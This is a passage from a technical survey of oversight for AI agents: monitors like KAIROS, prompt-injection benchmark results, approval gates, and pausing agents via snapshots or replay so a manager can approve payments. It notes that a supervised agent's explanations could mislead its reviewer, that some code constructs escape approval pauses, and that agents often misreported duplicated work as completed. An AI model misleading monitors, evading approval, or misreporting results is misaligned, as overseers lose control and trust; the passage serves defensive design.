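A person could answer 7.8 questions per task, but a question about one file in a temporary folder is hard to judge without context. AgentBouncer gives its model the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for making it. The explanation comes from the agent under supervision, so it could mislead a manager as easily as a model. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about the model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI. The products did block the action in all ten tests where the reviewing model's reply was broken or missing.

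### Holding effects until someone decides

AgentBouncer must allow or refuse each request before the program can continue, but sometimes the evidence needed to decide comes later. For example, a coding agent may follow an online guide and save a script that runs whenever it commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, and whether this one is harmful may become clear only when it runs.

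*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by holding doubtful effects while the agent continues. The agent runs in a small virtual machine whose file and network traffic passes through the monitor. KAIROS makes file changes in a separate layer, leaving the user's real files unchanged. If a web request would change something elsewhere, KAIROS holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. It cannot do this with requests for information, because the agent needs the real answer, so the decision to allow one must come before it is sent. Like an edit automaton, KAIROS can suppress an action and release it later.

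If `reconcile.py` tried to pay the supplier and KAIROS held the request, the script would continue with a stand-in receipt. Its next step, the confirmation email, would force a decision on the payment, because the prototype resolves held actions before it allows another external change. The supplier would therefore not receive an email about a payment that was still pending. But the script may already have used the stand-in receipt in its calculations. If the payment is refused, KAIROS can discard held file changes but cannot remove the false receipt from the agent's context, so it reports the refusal to the agent and relies on the agent to adjust.

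KAIROS decides most cases by applying the company's policy. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if details such as the recipient come from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to that destination. Everything else goes to a judge, which can be a person, although the tests used GPT-4.1. The judge rules on held effects together, so a manager could review a batch of file changes instead of reviewing each write separately.

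The tests measured prompt injection on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Injection cases | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 560 | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| AutoDojo, where the attacker adapts | 389 | 52.4% | 8.8% |

The agent completed 85.1 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7 percent without it. When KAIROS refused every doubtful effect instead of holding it for the judge, completion fell to 42.7 percent, and attacks succeeded about as rarely. About half of the completed tasks therefore depended on the judge. Holding effects lowered completion on AgentDyn, where the agent completed 37.1 percent of tasks under attack with KAIROS and 55.5 percent without a defense. Later steps often depended on an effect that KAIROS was still holding.

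These benchmarks use simulated tools that never touch a real file or network, so Hempel and colleagues connected KAIROS to them through an adapter. The policy then stated, for each tool, whether its action was reversible and which argument named the destination. At the real boundary, KAIROS would receive only file operations and web requests. The results in the table are therefore good evidence for the policy and for holding effects, but weaker evidence that KAIROS could make the same decisions from raw traffic. The researchers also measured the delay added at the real boundary, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 per web request.

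### Where to ask and where to refuse

A lower layer catches more actions but has less information about what they are for. Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap. A rule about tools can refer to a payment and its payee, while a rule at the boundary can refer only to a path or destination and the values sent there. When a rule cannot be expressed at that level, the judge must infer the action's purpose from the user's task and the history of the run.

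The company can avoid much of this difficulty by using the two levels for different purposes. The handler for `pay` has the supplier and the amount, so it sends the request to the manager for approval. The layer beneath only blocks other routes to the bank. The harness keeps the bank credentials, and the model's code runs where it has no connection to the bank. If `reconcile.py` tries to make a payment, the attempt fails, and the model has to call `pay` instead.

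A strict list of permitted actions would harm an invoice agent far less than it harmed the coding agent, because an invoice agent needs only a few known files and services. Joos and Pradel also suggest that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern. A company that gives its agent a shell and open-ended work cannot write such a list in advance, so it has to rely on a model or a person to judge unfamiliar requests and accept that some harmful ones will get through.

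## Pausing an agent by saving its execution state

After an approval gate stops a payment, the system must preserve the rest of the model's program, called the continuation, until the manager answers, even if the server restarts. One way is to save a snapshot of the continuation to disk. How hard this is depends on what the continuation contains.

### What a continuation contains

Suppose the company gives the agent 30 invoices at once, and only payments above 1,000 dollars need approval. The model writes a loop:

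```
def process(inv):
    entry   = record_invoice(inv.supplier, inv.amount)
    receipt = pay(inv.supplier, inv.amount)
    send_email(inv.supplier, entry, receipt)
    return inv.amount

total = 0
for inv in invoices:
    total = total + process(inv)
```

The first 11 invoices are small and go through. The twelfth is for 4,200 dollars, so the program stops at the call to `pay`. To continue from there later, the harness needs all of the following:

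| Part of the continuation | At the twelfth payment |
|---|---|
| Position in the code | the call to `pay`, which has no answer yet |
| Call stack (functions that have started but not finished) | the main program, waiting for `process` |
| Local variables | `inv` is the twelfth invoice and `entry` is 118 |
| Half-finished expressions | the old `total`, waiting for the twelfth amount |
| Reachable heap (all data the rest of the program can still use) | the 30 invoices and the loop's place in the list |

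The half-finished sum is easy to overlook because Python reads `total` before it calls `process` and keeps the old value in a temporary slot with no name in the program.

None of this is much data, but ordinary programs also hold things that are meaningful only inside their own process. A program refers to an open file by a number that the operating system gave to its process, and in another process the same number may refer to a different file or to nothing. A socket is one end of a network connection, and the bank will have closed the other end long before Thursday. If a Python program calls a library written in C, the stack may also contain native frames, which hold memory addresses that are valid only in that process. Other threads may also change the data while the harness copies it.

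Many languages also give programs no way to read or rebuild their own stack. Pettyjohn, Clements and colleagues (2005), in *Continuations from Generalized Stack Inspection*, worked around this on Microsoft's .NET platform by rewriting each function so it could save its own part of the stack. To capture a continuation, the program throws a special exception. Each waiting function catches it, adds a record of its local variables, and rethrows it to its caller, until the records cover the whole stack. The program can later rebuild the stack from these records. Developers can also restore a run by replaying it, and *Capturing the Future by Replaying the Past* (2017) showed that the replay logs of some web frameworks are equivalent to a serialized continuation.

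### Web servers that stored continuations

Web programmers had this problem long before there were AI agents. A server that sends someone a form cannot know whether the answer will come in a minute, next week or never. Queinnec, in *Inverting back the inversion of control or, Continuations versus page-centric programming*, proposed writing the whole exchange as a single program. His example asks for one number, then another, and displays their sum. Each question works like this:

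1. The program captures its continuation, and the server stores it in a table under a web address that is hard to guess.
2. The server sends the page with that address behind the submit button, and the thread ends.
3. When the user submits the form, the server looks up the address and calls the continuation with the answer.

If the page had "approve" and "refuse" buttons, this would be an approval gate that doesn't tie up a thread while it waits. Queinnec measured the size of continuations in an interpreter he had built for a programming course. The call stack took less than 1 kilobyte, but the data took about 100 kilobytes, partly because the interpreter saved every global variable, including standard functions that never change.

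The drawback was memory use. Users might return to any continuation, so the server had to keep them all or delete them after a time limit. Pettyjohn and colleagues avoided this by serializing the continuation into the page, in either the web address or a hidden form field. An ordinary web server could then run the program without storing anything between requests.

Their method worked only for code that they had rewritten, which excluded the standard libraries. One of their programs gave students a quiz with `map`, a library function that applies another function to every item in a list. If the program paused at the first question, the saved continuation lacked the part of `map` that would continue to the second question. The system detected such cases and raised an error, and the programmer had to write a replacement for `map`.

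### When the message history is enough

An agent that makes single tool calls has much less to save. Its harness is roughly this loop:

```
while True:
    reply = call_model(messages)
    if reply.is_message: return reply
    result = run_tool(reply.call)
    messages = messages + [reply.call, result]
```

Every approval pauses the harness at the same line, the call to `run_tool`, so the harness doesn't need to record its position. The only variables that matter are `messages` and `reply`, and both are already plain data. Saving the history and the pending call therefore preserves nearly everything a continuation would contain, and the harness can use a format that people can read and its later versions can load. For an agent like this, a serialized continuation would add little and would make the saved state depend on one interpreter.

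The history may describe the agent's files, but it does not contain them. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains coding agents by restarting them from points partway through a task, explains when a history and a copy of the disk are enough to restore an agent. Its harness runs every tool call as a shell command, waits for the command to finish, and forbids background processes, so at the end of a turn everything that persists outside the conversation is on disk. If the agent could leave a test server running, restoring the conversation and the files would not restart the server.

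When the model writes code to do the task, the harness cannot continue the run from the history alone. In the 30-invoice run, the history contains one tool call with the program as its argument. The 11 receipts and the number of the twelfth ledger entry exist only inside the running program.

Nested agents also need more than one history. Suppose a parent agent starts a child to pay the invoices, and the child's payment needs approval. Both conversations are now waiting, and the harness has to record which of the parent's calls the child's result will answer, which is in effect a call stack. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) builds one for agents that follow written procedures. The harness keeps the stack, the current step and the returned values outside the conversation, so compaction cannot remove them. When a sub-procedure finishes, the harness restores the procedure that was waiting, fills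 in the result, and moves to the next step.

The harness may keep important information in local variables. For example, it might keep a running total of the agent's spending and stop the agent when the total reaches 20,000 dollars in a day. If the server restarts and the harness reloads only the messages, the total goes back to zero. The developer can save the total too, but has to remember to save every such variable. A serialized continuation would include them all automatically, which Queinnec considered one of the method's main attractions.

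### Monty's snapshots

Monty is a Python interpreter for model-written code, made by Pydantic. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that Monty can save a paused program because the program holds no open files, sockets or threads. Everything the program needs to continue is in the interpreter's memory, and it can reach the outside world only through functions that the harness supplies. Samuel Colvin, Monty's creator, said on the Talk Python podcast (*Monty*, 2026) that when the program calls one of these functions, the interpreter stops and gives the harness a description of the call instead of running the function itself. If the answer will take two days, the harness can save the whole interpreter in a database and shut down.

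The invoice run would go as follows:

1. The harness starts the program. Whenever the program calls `record_invoice`, `pay` or `send_email`, Monty stops and returns an object containing the function's name, its arguments and the position of the call in the code.
2. For most calls, the harness runs the tool and resumes the program with the result.
3. At the twelfth payment, the harness calls `dump()`, which turns the paused interpreter into bytes. It stores the bytes with the approval request, and the process can end.
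4. When the manager approves, another process, possibly on another machine, loads the bytes into a fresh session and receives the same pending call. It makes the payment and resumes the program with the receipt.

In simplified code, the last step is:

```
call = session.load_snapshot(saved)
receipt = bank_payment(*call.args)
call = call.resume({'return_value': receipt})
```

If the manager refuses, the harness can resume the program with an exception instead, as in OCaml. The program can then move on to the thirteenth invoice if the model wrote code to handle the exception.

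Monty's language has no effect handlers, but the external call acts as an operation and the harness's loop acts as the handler. The loop resembles a shallow handler because the saved continuation includes none of the harness's rules. If the process that loads the snapshot lacks the approval rule, any large payments among the remaining 18 go out unchecked. Because the rules are separate from the snapshot, the company can also tighten the approval rule on Wednesday and have the new version apply to the rest of the run.

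Loading a snapshot restores the program but not everything around it:

| State | After loading |
|---|---|
| Variables, functions and classes | restored |
| Call stack | restored |
| Execution time used so far | restored, and the wait does not count towards the limit |
| Access to folders on the host machine | the harness has to grant it again |
| Changes to a temporary overlay on a folder | lost |
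| Objects that belong to the harness | replaced by stand-ins whose methods raise errors |

Monty has no record of which folders the program could use before, so it cannot warn a harness that grants the wrong ones.

Pydantic says a snapshot takes up a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a snapshot of a small virtual machine. A program that has loaded a huge table into a variable will produce a much larger snapshot. If the snapshot would exceed 256 MiB, `dump()` fails, and the paused program can still continue, but only while its process keeps running. Ending the process during a wait adds little delay, because a new sandbox is ready quickly. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 0.80 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a Docker container on the same machine.

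Monty supports only part of Python. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists what is missing, including all third-party packages and much of the standard library. If a program needs a package for reading spreadsheets, the harness has to offer that as an external function. Monty also still has one form of the problem with `map`. The model could replace the loop with a harmless-looking expression such as `sum(map(process, invoices))` or `list(map(process, invoices))`. The second version could not wait for the manager at `pay`, because Monty cannot pause inside a function that `list` is calling through `map`.

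The harness also needs to check what it shows the manager. Pydantic's *Worker execution* warns that some values, such as an instance of a class the model has defined, have no equivalent outside the sandbox. Monty converts these to text without raising an error. If the program passes its own `Supplier` object to `pay`, the approval request might name the supplier as `<Supplier object at 0x5>`. A harness should reject such a call before it reaches the manager.

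Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the documentation for an earlier release of Monty, called the project experimental and "not ready for prime time". Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it stable.

### OpenClaw's snapshots

OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue had to stop from deleting her emails, has a similar feature for model-written JavaScript, which is experimental and off by default. OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals* describes two ways of running the code. The default uses Node, a widely used JavaScript runtime, and keeps a paused program alive in a worker thread. An optional plugin uses QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, and saves a snapshot of the engine's state. In both cases, each tool call inside the program goes through OpenClaw's usual approval policy.

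Only the QuickJS version produces a snapshot, and OpenClaw keeps it in memory, not on disk. Paused runs expire after a set time, each process can hold at most 64 of them, and a restart discards them all. If the server restarted while the manager was considering the twelfth payment, the first 11 payments would stand, but the program that would have made the rest would be lost. Saving the state as bytes helps with a two-day wait only if the harness stores the bytes somewhere that outlives the process.

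Keeping everything in one process makes a paused run easier to control. OpenClaw tracks each run by an identifier and does not resume a run that has expired, belongs to another session, or is already resuming. A harness that stores snapshots in a database has to implement these checks itself.

### What can change during the wait

A snapshot taken on Tuesday preserves what the program had read by then. By Thursday, a colleague may have paid one of the invoices by hand, or a supplier may have changed banks, but the `invoices` list still contains the old details. Every payment has to go through the harness, so the harness can compare the payment's details with current records. If the details have changed, the harness also has to determine whether the manager's approval still holds.

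The interpreter may also change during the wait. Monty marks each snapshot with a format version, and even a minor bug-fix release can introduce a new one. Version 1.7.0 rejects snapshots in format 18, while newer builds that use format 18 can still load format 17. Upgrading to one of these builds during the wait would therefore be safe, but after a return to 1.7.0, runs paused on the newer build could not resume from their snapshots. When a snapshot is too old to load, the harness has to rebuild the session by running its code again, which risks repeating payments. A company could instead keep a few workers on the old version until their last paused run has finished.

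Pettyjohn and colleagues had a related problem. A programmer could change a web program while a user was still filling in its form, and an old continuation might then resume in the wrong part of the new program. They labelled each continuation with a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's code, so the server could recognise and refuse outdated ones. Monty's snapshots include the model's compiled functions, which removes most of this danger. But built-in functions come from the version of Monty that loads the snapshot, so a call to `map` may return a list before the pause and a lazy sequence after it.

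Snapshots can also expose private data. In the quiz program, the continuation included the list of questions and their correct answers, because the program still needed the list. A page that stored the continuation in its address or in a hidden field could have revealed the answers to the student. A snapshot of the invoice run would contain the details of all 30 suppliers, even though the manager is deciding on only one. It need not contain the bank password, because the harness can use the password in its own code for `pay` without passing it to the program. Monty also starts its workers without the host's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.

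Someone with write access to the stored bytes could change the account numbers of the remaining suppliers or replace the program altogether. Monty makes some basic checks when it loads a snapshot, but it does not verify who produced it. Pydantic advises loading only snapshots from trusted storage, or attaching a cryptographic signature and checking it before loading. A signature lets the harness detect altered bytes, but not an exact copy of a signed snapshot.

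### Copying a snapshot

Pydantic's *Suspend & Resume* specifies that a paused call can resume at most once, and a second attempt raises an error. This is the one-shot rule, as in OCaml. But the rule applies to the object in memory, and the harness can load the same bytes into two sessions:

```
a = session_1.load_snapshot(saved)
b = session_2.load_snapshot(saved)
```

Now `a` and `b` can each resume once, so the part of the program after the twelfth payment can run twice. The bytes are therefore, in effect, a multi-shot continuation. Monty allows this by design, and Pydantic lists exploring several branches from one snapshot as one use.

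This lets the harness rehearse the rest of a Python program before the manager decides. It can run one copy with simulated answers, discard it, and resume another for real.

Without such care, copying is dangerous. The manager might click "approve" twice, or a message queue might deliver the same approval to two workers. Monty's rule doesn't stop both workers from loading the snapshot, paying the twelfth supplier and carrying on. If the other 18 payments are too small to need approval, the company pays 19 suppliers twice and enters 18 invoices in the ledger a second time.

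Queinnec found that web users caused this kind of repetition all the time, by pressing the "Back" button or opening a copy of a page. In his example, someone enters 123 in one window and 100 in a copy of it, then returns to the first window and adds 201. The program displays 301 instead of 324, because both continuations used the same global variable and the second window had overwritten the 123. He fixed this with local variables, which gave each window its own number. Two copies of a Monty snapshot already have separate memory, but they still share the company's ledger and bank account.

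Where repetition was unwanted, Queinnec let each form return only once. A flag recorded whether the user had already answered, and a second answer produced a page reading "Too late!" This works because every use of the continuation shares one flag in the server's memory. If the flag were a variable in a Monty program, `dump()` would save it in the snapshot, and every copy loaded from that snapshot would start with the flag unset. The harness therefore has to keep the flag outside the snapshot.

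*Continuations* (2024) describes a system for online studies that does this with its table of stored continuations. Once a participant has visited a continuation's address, the system removes it from the table, so pressing "Back" cannot repeat an earlier step. A company that keeps its paused runs in a database can have each worker claim a run before loading it:

```
UPDATE paused_runs SET status = 'resumed'
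WHERE id = 12 AND status = 'waiting'
```

The first worker's command changes the row, so the second worker's command finds no row still waiting and that worker stops. The check and the change have to be a single command, because two workers that first read the status and then updated it could both find the run waiting. Any other program with access to the bytes, such as a tool for restoring backups, has to claim runs the same way.

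Claiming a run prevents a second resumption, but if the worker crashes after claiming it, the row does not show whether the bank received the payment. The harness needs either a way to check with the bank or an idempotent payment call, which the bank recognises as a repeat if it is sent again.

The same uncertainty can arise without a crash when Monty runs on a remote server. Suppose the harness has paid the supplier and sends the receipt back to Monty just as the server is shutting down. The server replies with a snapshot from before the receipt arrived. When the harness loads that snapshot elsewhere, the program requests the same payment again. If the harness saved the receipt when the bank first sent it, the harness can answer the repeated request with that receipt instead of paying again.

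## Pausing an agent by replaying its history

A snapshot needs an interpreter that can save a paused program, as Monty can. *Durable Functions* (Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues, 2021) points out that mainstream language runtimes cannot do this. Replay, usually called durable execution, works in these languages too, because the harness only has to store the result of each operation and run the program again from the start.

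### The replay algorithm

The program performs every operation through one function, which keeps a numbered log:

```
perform(op, args):
    n = n + 1
    if log[n] exists:
        if log[n] is not for op(args): stop with an error
        return log[n].result
    if op needs approval and nobody has approved it:
        store op(args) as pending and end this run
    result = run(op, args)
    log[n] = (op, args, result)
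    return result
```

The counter `n` starts at zero each time the program runs. In the 30-invoice run, the first 11 invoices produce three log entries each, and the ledger entry for the twelfth brings the total to 34. The payment that needs approval is operation 35, so the harness stores it as pending and ends the program. When the manager approves on Thursday, the harness restarts the program from its first line. The first 34 operations return their logged results without touching the ledger, the bank or anyone's inbox. By then `inv`, `entry` and the half-finished sum have the values they had on Tuesday. Operation 35 has no log entry, so the harness makes the payment and the program continues past the point where it stopped.

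This function is in effect a handler that never stores a continuation, because rerunning the same program with the same answers recreates the same continuation.

Burckhardt and colleagues proved a version of this for Durable Functions, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Developers there write an orchestration, which the system replays, and put calls to the outside world in separate functions whose results the system logs. In the formal model, a history `h` lists the messages that an orchestration has received and sent. Replay feeds in the received messages again and suppresses the sent ones. If `h ▷ x` means that replaying `h` brings the program to state `x`, the proof rests on two facts:

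```
if h ▷ x and h ▷ x', then x = x'
if h ▷ x, and running on from x gives state x' and history h', then h' ▷ x'
```

The first fact means that a history leads to only one state, and the second means that the recording captures everything the program needs. A system that stores histories can therefore match every step of a system that stores execution states, and vice versa.

The first fact is easy to prove for the model's small language, which has no clocks or random numbers. In Python or JavaScript, the programmer has to make it true. The proof covers the program's state but not calls to outside services, because a worker that fails and retries may repeat such a call, with effects visible outside the system, such as the bank paying more than once.

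### What the program has to guarantee

The code between operations must be deterministic. If the model's program uses today's date to skip invoices that are not yet due, an invoice it skipped on Tuesday may be due when the program is replayed on Thursday. The replay then requests a ledger entry that the log does not contain at that point. The AWS guide *Determinism during replay* lists other values that can change between runs, such as random identifiers, database reads and configuration flags. The program should get all these values, including the date, through logged steps, so that Thursday's replay receives Tuesday's date.

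Every effect must go through the log, or it happens again on each replay. A less obvious mistake is to change data outside a logged step from within it. AWS gives the example of a step that saves an item and adds its receipt to a list outside the step. This works on the first run, but on replay the system returns the step's stored result without running its code, so the list stays empty. The step should return the receipt, and the surrounding program should add it to the list.

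Replay must also match each call to its own log entry. Counting calls is enough when the program makes them one at a time. If it starts several at once, they may arrive in a different order during replay, and unless the system also checks their arguments, it could return one supplier's receipt for a payment to another.

### LangGraph restarts the node

LangGraph, a framework for building agents from the company LangChain, replays less of the program. The developer divides the program into functions called nodes, and LangGraph saves the data that passes between them. To get a decision, a node calls `interrupt`, which pauses the run by raising an exception. After the answer arrives, LangGraph restarts that node from its beginning without rerunning earlier nodes, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer.

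Here is the invoice in one node:

```
def handle_invoice(state):
    entry = record_invoice(state.supplier, 4200)
    if interrupt("Pay 4,200 dollars?"):
        receipt = pay(state.supplier, 4200)
        send_email(state.supplier, entry, receipt)
```

| Line | Tuesday | Thursday, after approval |
|---|---|---|
| `record_invoice` | creates entry 118 | creates entry 119 |
| `interrupt` | pauses the run | returns yes |
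| `pay` | not reached | pays 4,200 dollars |
| `send_email` | not reached | mentions entry 119 |

The company pays once but has two ledger entries for one invoice. The second entry appears even if the manager refuses, and another `interrupt` later in the node would cause a third.

LangChain documents this behaviour clearly, but it still surprises developers. In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony described duplicate log lines after every resume and asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming. The reply was that there is no supported way to do this, and that developers should expect code before an `interrupt` to run again.

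Recomputing a value during replay can be worse than repeating a ledger entry, because the agent may then do something the user didn't approve. *LangGraph HITL*, a blog post by a developer called anton, demonstrates this with a toy betting agent. The agent's node fetched scores for two footballers, recommended Messi by 4 to 2, and asked the user to confirm. After the user agreed, the node fetched the scores again, found Ronaldo ahead by 5 to 1, and returned a confirmed bet on Ronaldo.

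The same thing can happen with a payee:

```
def handle_invoice(state):
    payee = match_supplier(state.invoice)     # asks a language model
    if interrupt("Pay 4,200 dollars to " + payee + "?"):
        pay(payee, 4200)
```

On Tuesday the model matches the invoice to Northfield Supplies, and the manager approves. On Thursday the node calls the model again, and the model picks Northfield Services. LangGraph matches answers to `interrupt` calls by their order within the node, not by the question, so the manager's approval now authorises a payment to a company the manager never saw.

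LangChain recommends several remedies:

- **Separate nodes.** One node chooses the payee, another makes the ledger entry, another asks the manager and a last one pays. The payee is then saved data by the time the manager sees it.
- **Idempotent steps.** `record_invoice` can look for an entry with the same invoice number before it creates one.
- **Stored task results.** A developer can mark a function inside a node as a task. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, LangGraph then retrieves its result on resuming instead of running it again.

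Separate nodes look like the safest choice for approvals. anton found that stored tasks worked locally but ran again, without an error, on LangGraph's hosted server, and fixed the problem by splitting the node. The forum reply also suggested having a node mark a step as done in the saved data. This probably won't work for code before an `interrupt`, because the paused node has not yet returned its changes for LangGraph to save.

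Saved values can become outdated, as in a snapshot, so LangChain also advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies just before the effect if the wait was long. If the supplier's bank details have changed, the manager should decide again, because using the new details without asking would bring back the original fault.

### How Code Mode replays model-written code

A developer can divide a workflow into nodes in advance, but not a program that a model writes during the run. Cloudflare's Code Mode replays such programs in full. In Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime*, the developer marks a method as needing approval with one setting, `requiresApproval: true`. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes what happens next. For the three-line invoice program, with `pay` marked in this way, the steps are:

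1. The program starts in a fresh sandbox that has no credentials and, by default, no network access. It can reach the ledger and the bank only through connectors, which the company supplies.
2. `record_invoice` becomes call 1. Code Mode marks it "executing", runs it, and then stores entry 118 and marks the call "applied".
3. `pay` becomes call 2. Code Mode stores its name and arguments as pending and aborts the program, which receives no provisional answer.
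4. The manager approves. Code Mode runs the same source code in another sandbox and answers call 1 from the log.
5. The program reaches call 2 again. Code Mode makes the payment, stores the receipt and lets the program continue to the email.

On every pass, each numbered call must have the same connector, method and arguments as before. If the payee were different on Thursday, the run would therefore end with an error, whereas LangGraph's node would have made the payment. The language model's match would usually stay the same anyway, because the program would get it through a logged call.

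The model still has to write code that replays correctly. Any code that reads the clock or generates random numbers should go inside `codemode.step()`, which logs the value. A program that may pause should also avoid starting several calls at once, since a different order on the second pass causes the same error. A missing step will usually stop the run rather than cause a wrong payment, but the run may stop partway through a batch. If the model responds to the reported failure with a new program that starts again from the first invoice, that program would pay again the suppliers already paid.

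A refusal also ends the run. Unlike in Monty, the program gets no chance to clean up, so the ledger entry stays. The company can ask for a rollback, which goes through the completed calls in reverse order and runs each call's undo function, if it has one. That works for a ledger entry but not for an email.

### When a crash hides whether the payment happened

All these systems log a result after the operation has run. A careful harness also makes a note beforehand, so a payment involves three steps:

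```
1. log "executing"
2. the bank pays
3. log "applied" and the receipt
```

A crash between steps 1 and 2, before the supplier is paid, leaves the same log as a crash between steps 2 and 3, after the supplier is paid. Reordering the log entries doesn't help, because the log and the bank are separate systems and a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other is.

When a crash interrupts a payment, the harness must risk either a duplicate payment or a missed one. By default, AWS reruns an interrupted step, which may pay the supplier twice. For each step, developers can instead have AWS log the start before running it and raise an error after a crash rather than rerun it, which may leave the supplier unpaid. Even this setting can pay twice if the developer has told AWS to retry failed steps. Pydantic uses the more cautious setting for a card charge in its example of an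 agent running on AWS. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes an operating layer for agents, also blocks automatic replay after an unknown outcome until the system has enough evidence to determine what happened.

Checking the bank's records before paying again seems like an obvious solution. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that it is not enough. Suppose a payment request times out. Either the network lost it, or it is still on its way and the bank will carry it out after a delay `δ`. Until then, the harness sees the same thing in both cases: a timeout, and no payment in the records. Let `T` be the longest the harness takes to finish the job when the request was lost, and `λ` the time a payment takes to appear in the records. To finish the job, the harness must send the payment again within `T`. Therefore:

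```
if δ > T + λ, the harness also sends it again when the first request
is still on its way, and the bank pays twice
```

A harness that knows the longest possible delay can wait for it to pass and then check, but few services document one.

An idempotency key solves the problem at the bank's end. The harness attaches a unique key to the payment and uses the same key for every retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payments company saves the first result for each key and returns it for any repeat. If the amount or another parameter has changed, Stripe returns an error. The harness can then resend the payment until it gets an answer, and if the original request arrives late, it won't cause a second payment because it has the same key.

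The key has to survive the crash, because if the program generates a random key and loses it, the retry looks like a new payment. The harness can log the key as its own step before paying, or build it from the run's identifier and the call's number, such as `run-12/35`. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes a key from the agent, the type of action, the arguments and a rounded timestamp. That is riskier for invoices, because a retry in the next time period gets a new key. Two genuine payments of the same amount in one period also share a key, so the supplier receives only one.

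Keys also expire: Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats any request that reuses the key as new. The manager's two-day wait is harmless because the harness doesn't send the key until after the approval. But if the harness crashes while paying on Thursday and nobody restarts it until Monday, it should check the bank's records before resending the request.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services with faults of this kind, in 25,930 runs. When the service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the strongest models checked first and almost never repeated the action. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs. Letting agents attach a key to every write reduced duplicates across the tests from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried, so the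 harness should attach the key itself. When it did, 99 percent of runs carried out every action exactly once. The agents' own reports were a poor way to find duplicates, because in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

### Code that changes during the wait

A log is valid only for the program that produced it, so Code Mode stores the source with each run. But sometimes the program has to change, for example to fix a bug that stops it at the twelfth invoice. If the model writes a corrected version and the harness starts again without the log, it repeats 11 payments. If the harness keeps the log, a correction to an earlier payment may have no effect, because many replay systems match calls by position without comparing arguments. If the model changed the third payment from 900 to 950 dollars, the program would receive the receipt for 900 dollars and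 continue as if it had paid 950.

Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, propose rules for what a rewrite may change. They identify each call by three things:

```
identity = (place in the code, parallel branch, number of earlier calls there)
```

The twelfth payment is the call to `pay` inside `process`, in no parallel branch, with 11 earlier calls. Before the new program runs, a checker compares it with the log. It rejects the program if any call expression that has already produced a result has disappeared or changed. The model may edit the code around those calls and add new ones. While the program runs, the harness applies three rules:

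| Call in the new program | Response |
|---|---|
| Logged identity, same arguments | return the stored result |
| Logged identity, different arguments | stop the run |
| New identity | run the call and log it |

The harness also reports any logged call that the new program skips.

These rules reject some harmless edits. If the model moves `pay` into a helper function, the program behaves as before, but the call has a new place in the code and would count as a new payment. Jiang and colleagues prove that a system which identifies calls only from their immediate context cannot avoid this. The system needs a call's position to avoid giving it the result of an identical call elsewhere in the program, but then moving the call changes its identity.

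They tested the contract mainly on programs that generate images, where a repeated call costs money. The checker accepted 22 of 26 repaired programs, which reused 258 stored results without repeating a call. In another test, a model was told to change a value used by a completed call in each of 20 programs, and the harness stopped all 20. A system that replays by position would have returned the old result each time. Models need to know which calls are fixed. When the prompt listed the completed calls, 8 of 12 repairs passed the checker, compared with 3 of 12 when the model had only the error message. The samples are small and none of the tests involved an approval, but a repeated payment is the same kind of failure as a repeated image call.

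### Choosing between replay and snapshots

| | Replay | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| What the harness stores | the program and every logged result | the paused program's memory |
| Code changes during the wait | new code has to repeat the logged calls | the old code continues, if the interpreter still accepts the format |
| Clocks and random numbers | the program has to log them | no restriction |
| Language support | most mainstream languages | an interpreter that can save its state |

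Whether a snapshot or a replay log takes less storage depends on the program. If the program reads a large table and keeps only the total, a snapshot can be tiny, but replay needs the whole table again. Code Mode does not store any value longer than 1,000,000 characters, and its suggested workaround is to save the data elsewhere and pass a reference. If a large read is safe to repeat, a connector can fetch the data again during replay, though the data may have changed. A program that builds a large structure from a few small inputs has a short log and a large snapshot.

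Replay also takes longer as the history grows. If all 30 payments needed approval, the harness would replay the program 30 times and answer 1,335 operations from the log. That is trivial for invoices, but an agent that runs for months needs another approach. Durable Functions lets a long program restart with a fresh history, passing on only the data it still needs.

Replay is usually the practical choice for ordinary code that a company's own developers write, because they can keep their language and learn replay's rules. Snapshots suit model-written code better, since the model doesn't have to log the date or avoid parallel calls. With either method, the harness should log each receipt and use idempotency keys.

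## How agent frameworks behave when a run resumes

Most developers rely on an agent framework to save and resume runs instead of writing their own snapshot or replay code, so the framework's design determines how a resumed run treats work that had already finished. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares the documentation of three frameworks and finds three incompatible policies. CrewAI promises that a restored run continues "without re-running completed work". The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation tells developers to make earlier work safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks and reuses them. A developer who moved the invoice agent from one framework to another could start paying suppliers twice without any error.

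### Six properties of a correct resumption

Khan proposes a common standard with six properties. The examples here use the run of 30 invoices that stops for approval at the twelfth:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| The run continues from the recorded point | After a crash at the twelfth invoice, the run goes on from there with the total it had reached |
| Effects happen at most once | The eleventh supplier does not receive a second payment |
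| Different answers give different branches | If a developer goes back to the saved approval and answers "refuse" this time, the new branch follows the refusal |
| The framework saves only valid state | If a list of receipts may contain only text, the framework rejects a list with an empty value in it |
| One approval works once | A second click on "approve" does nothing |
| Recovery depends only on saved state | Two servers that load the same saved run skip and repeat the same steps |

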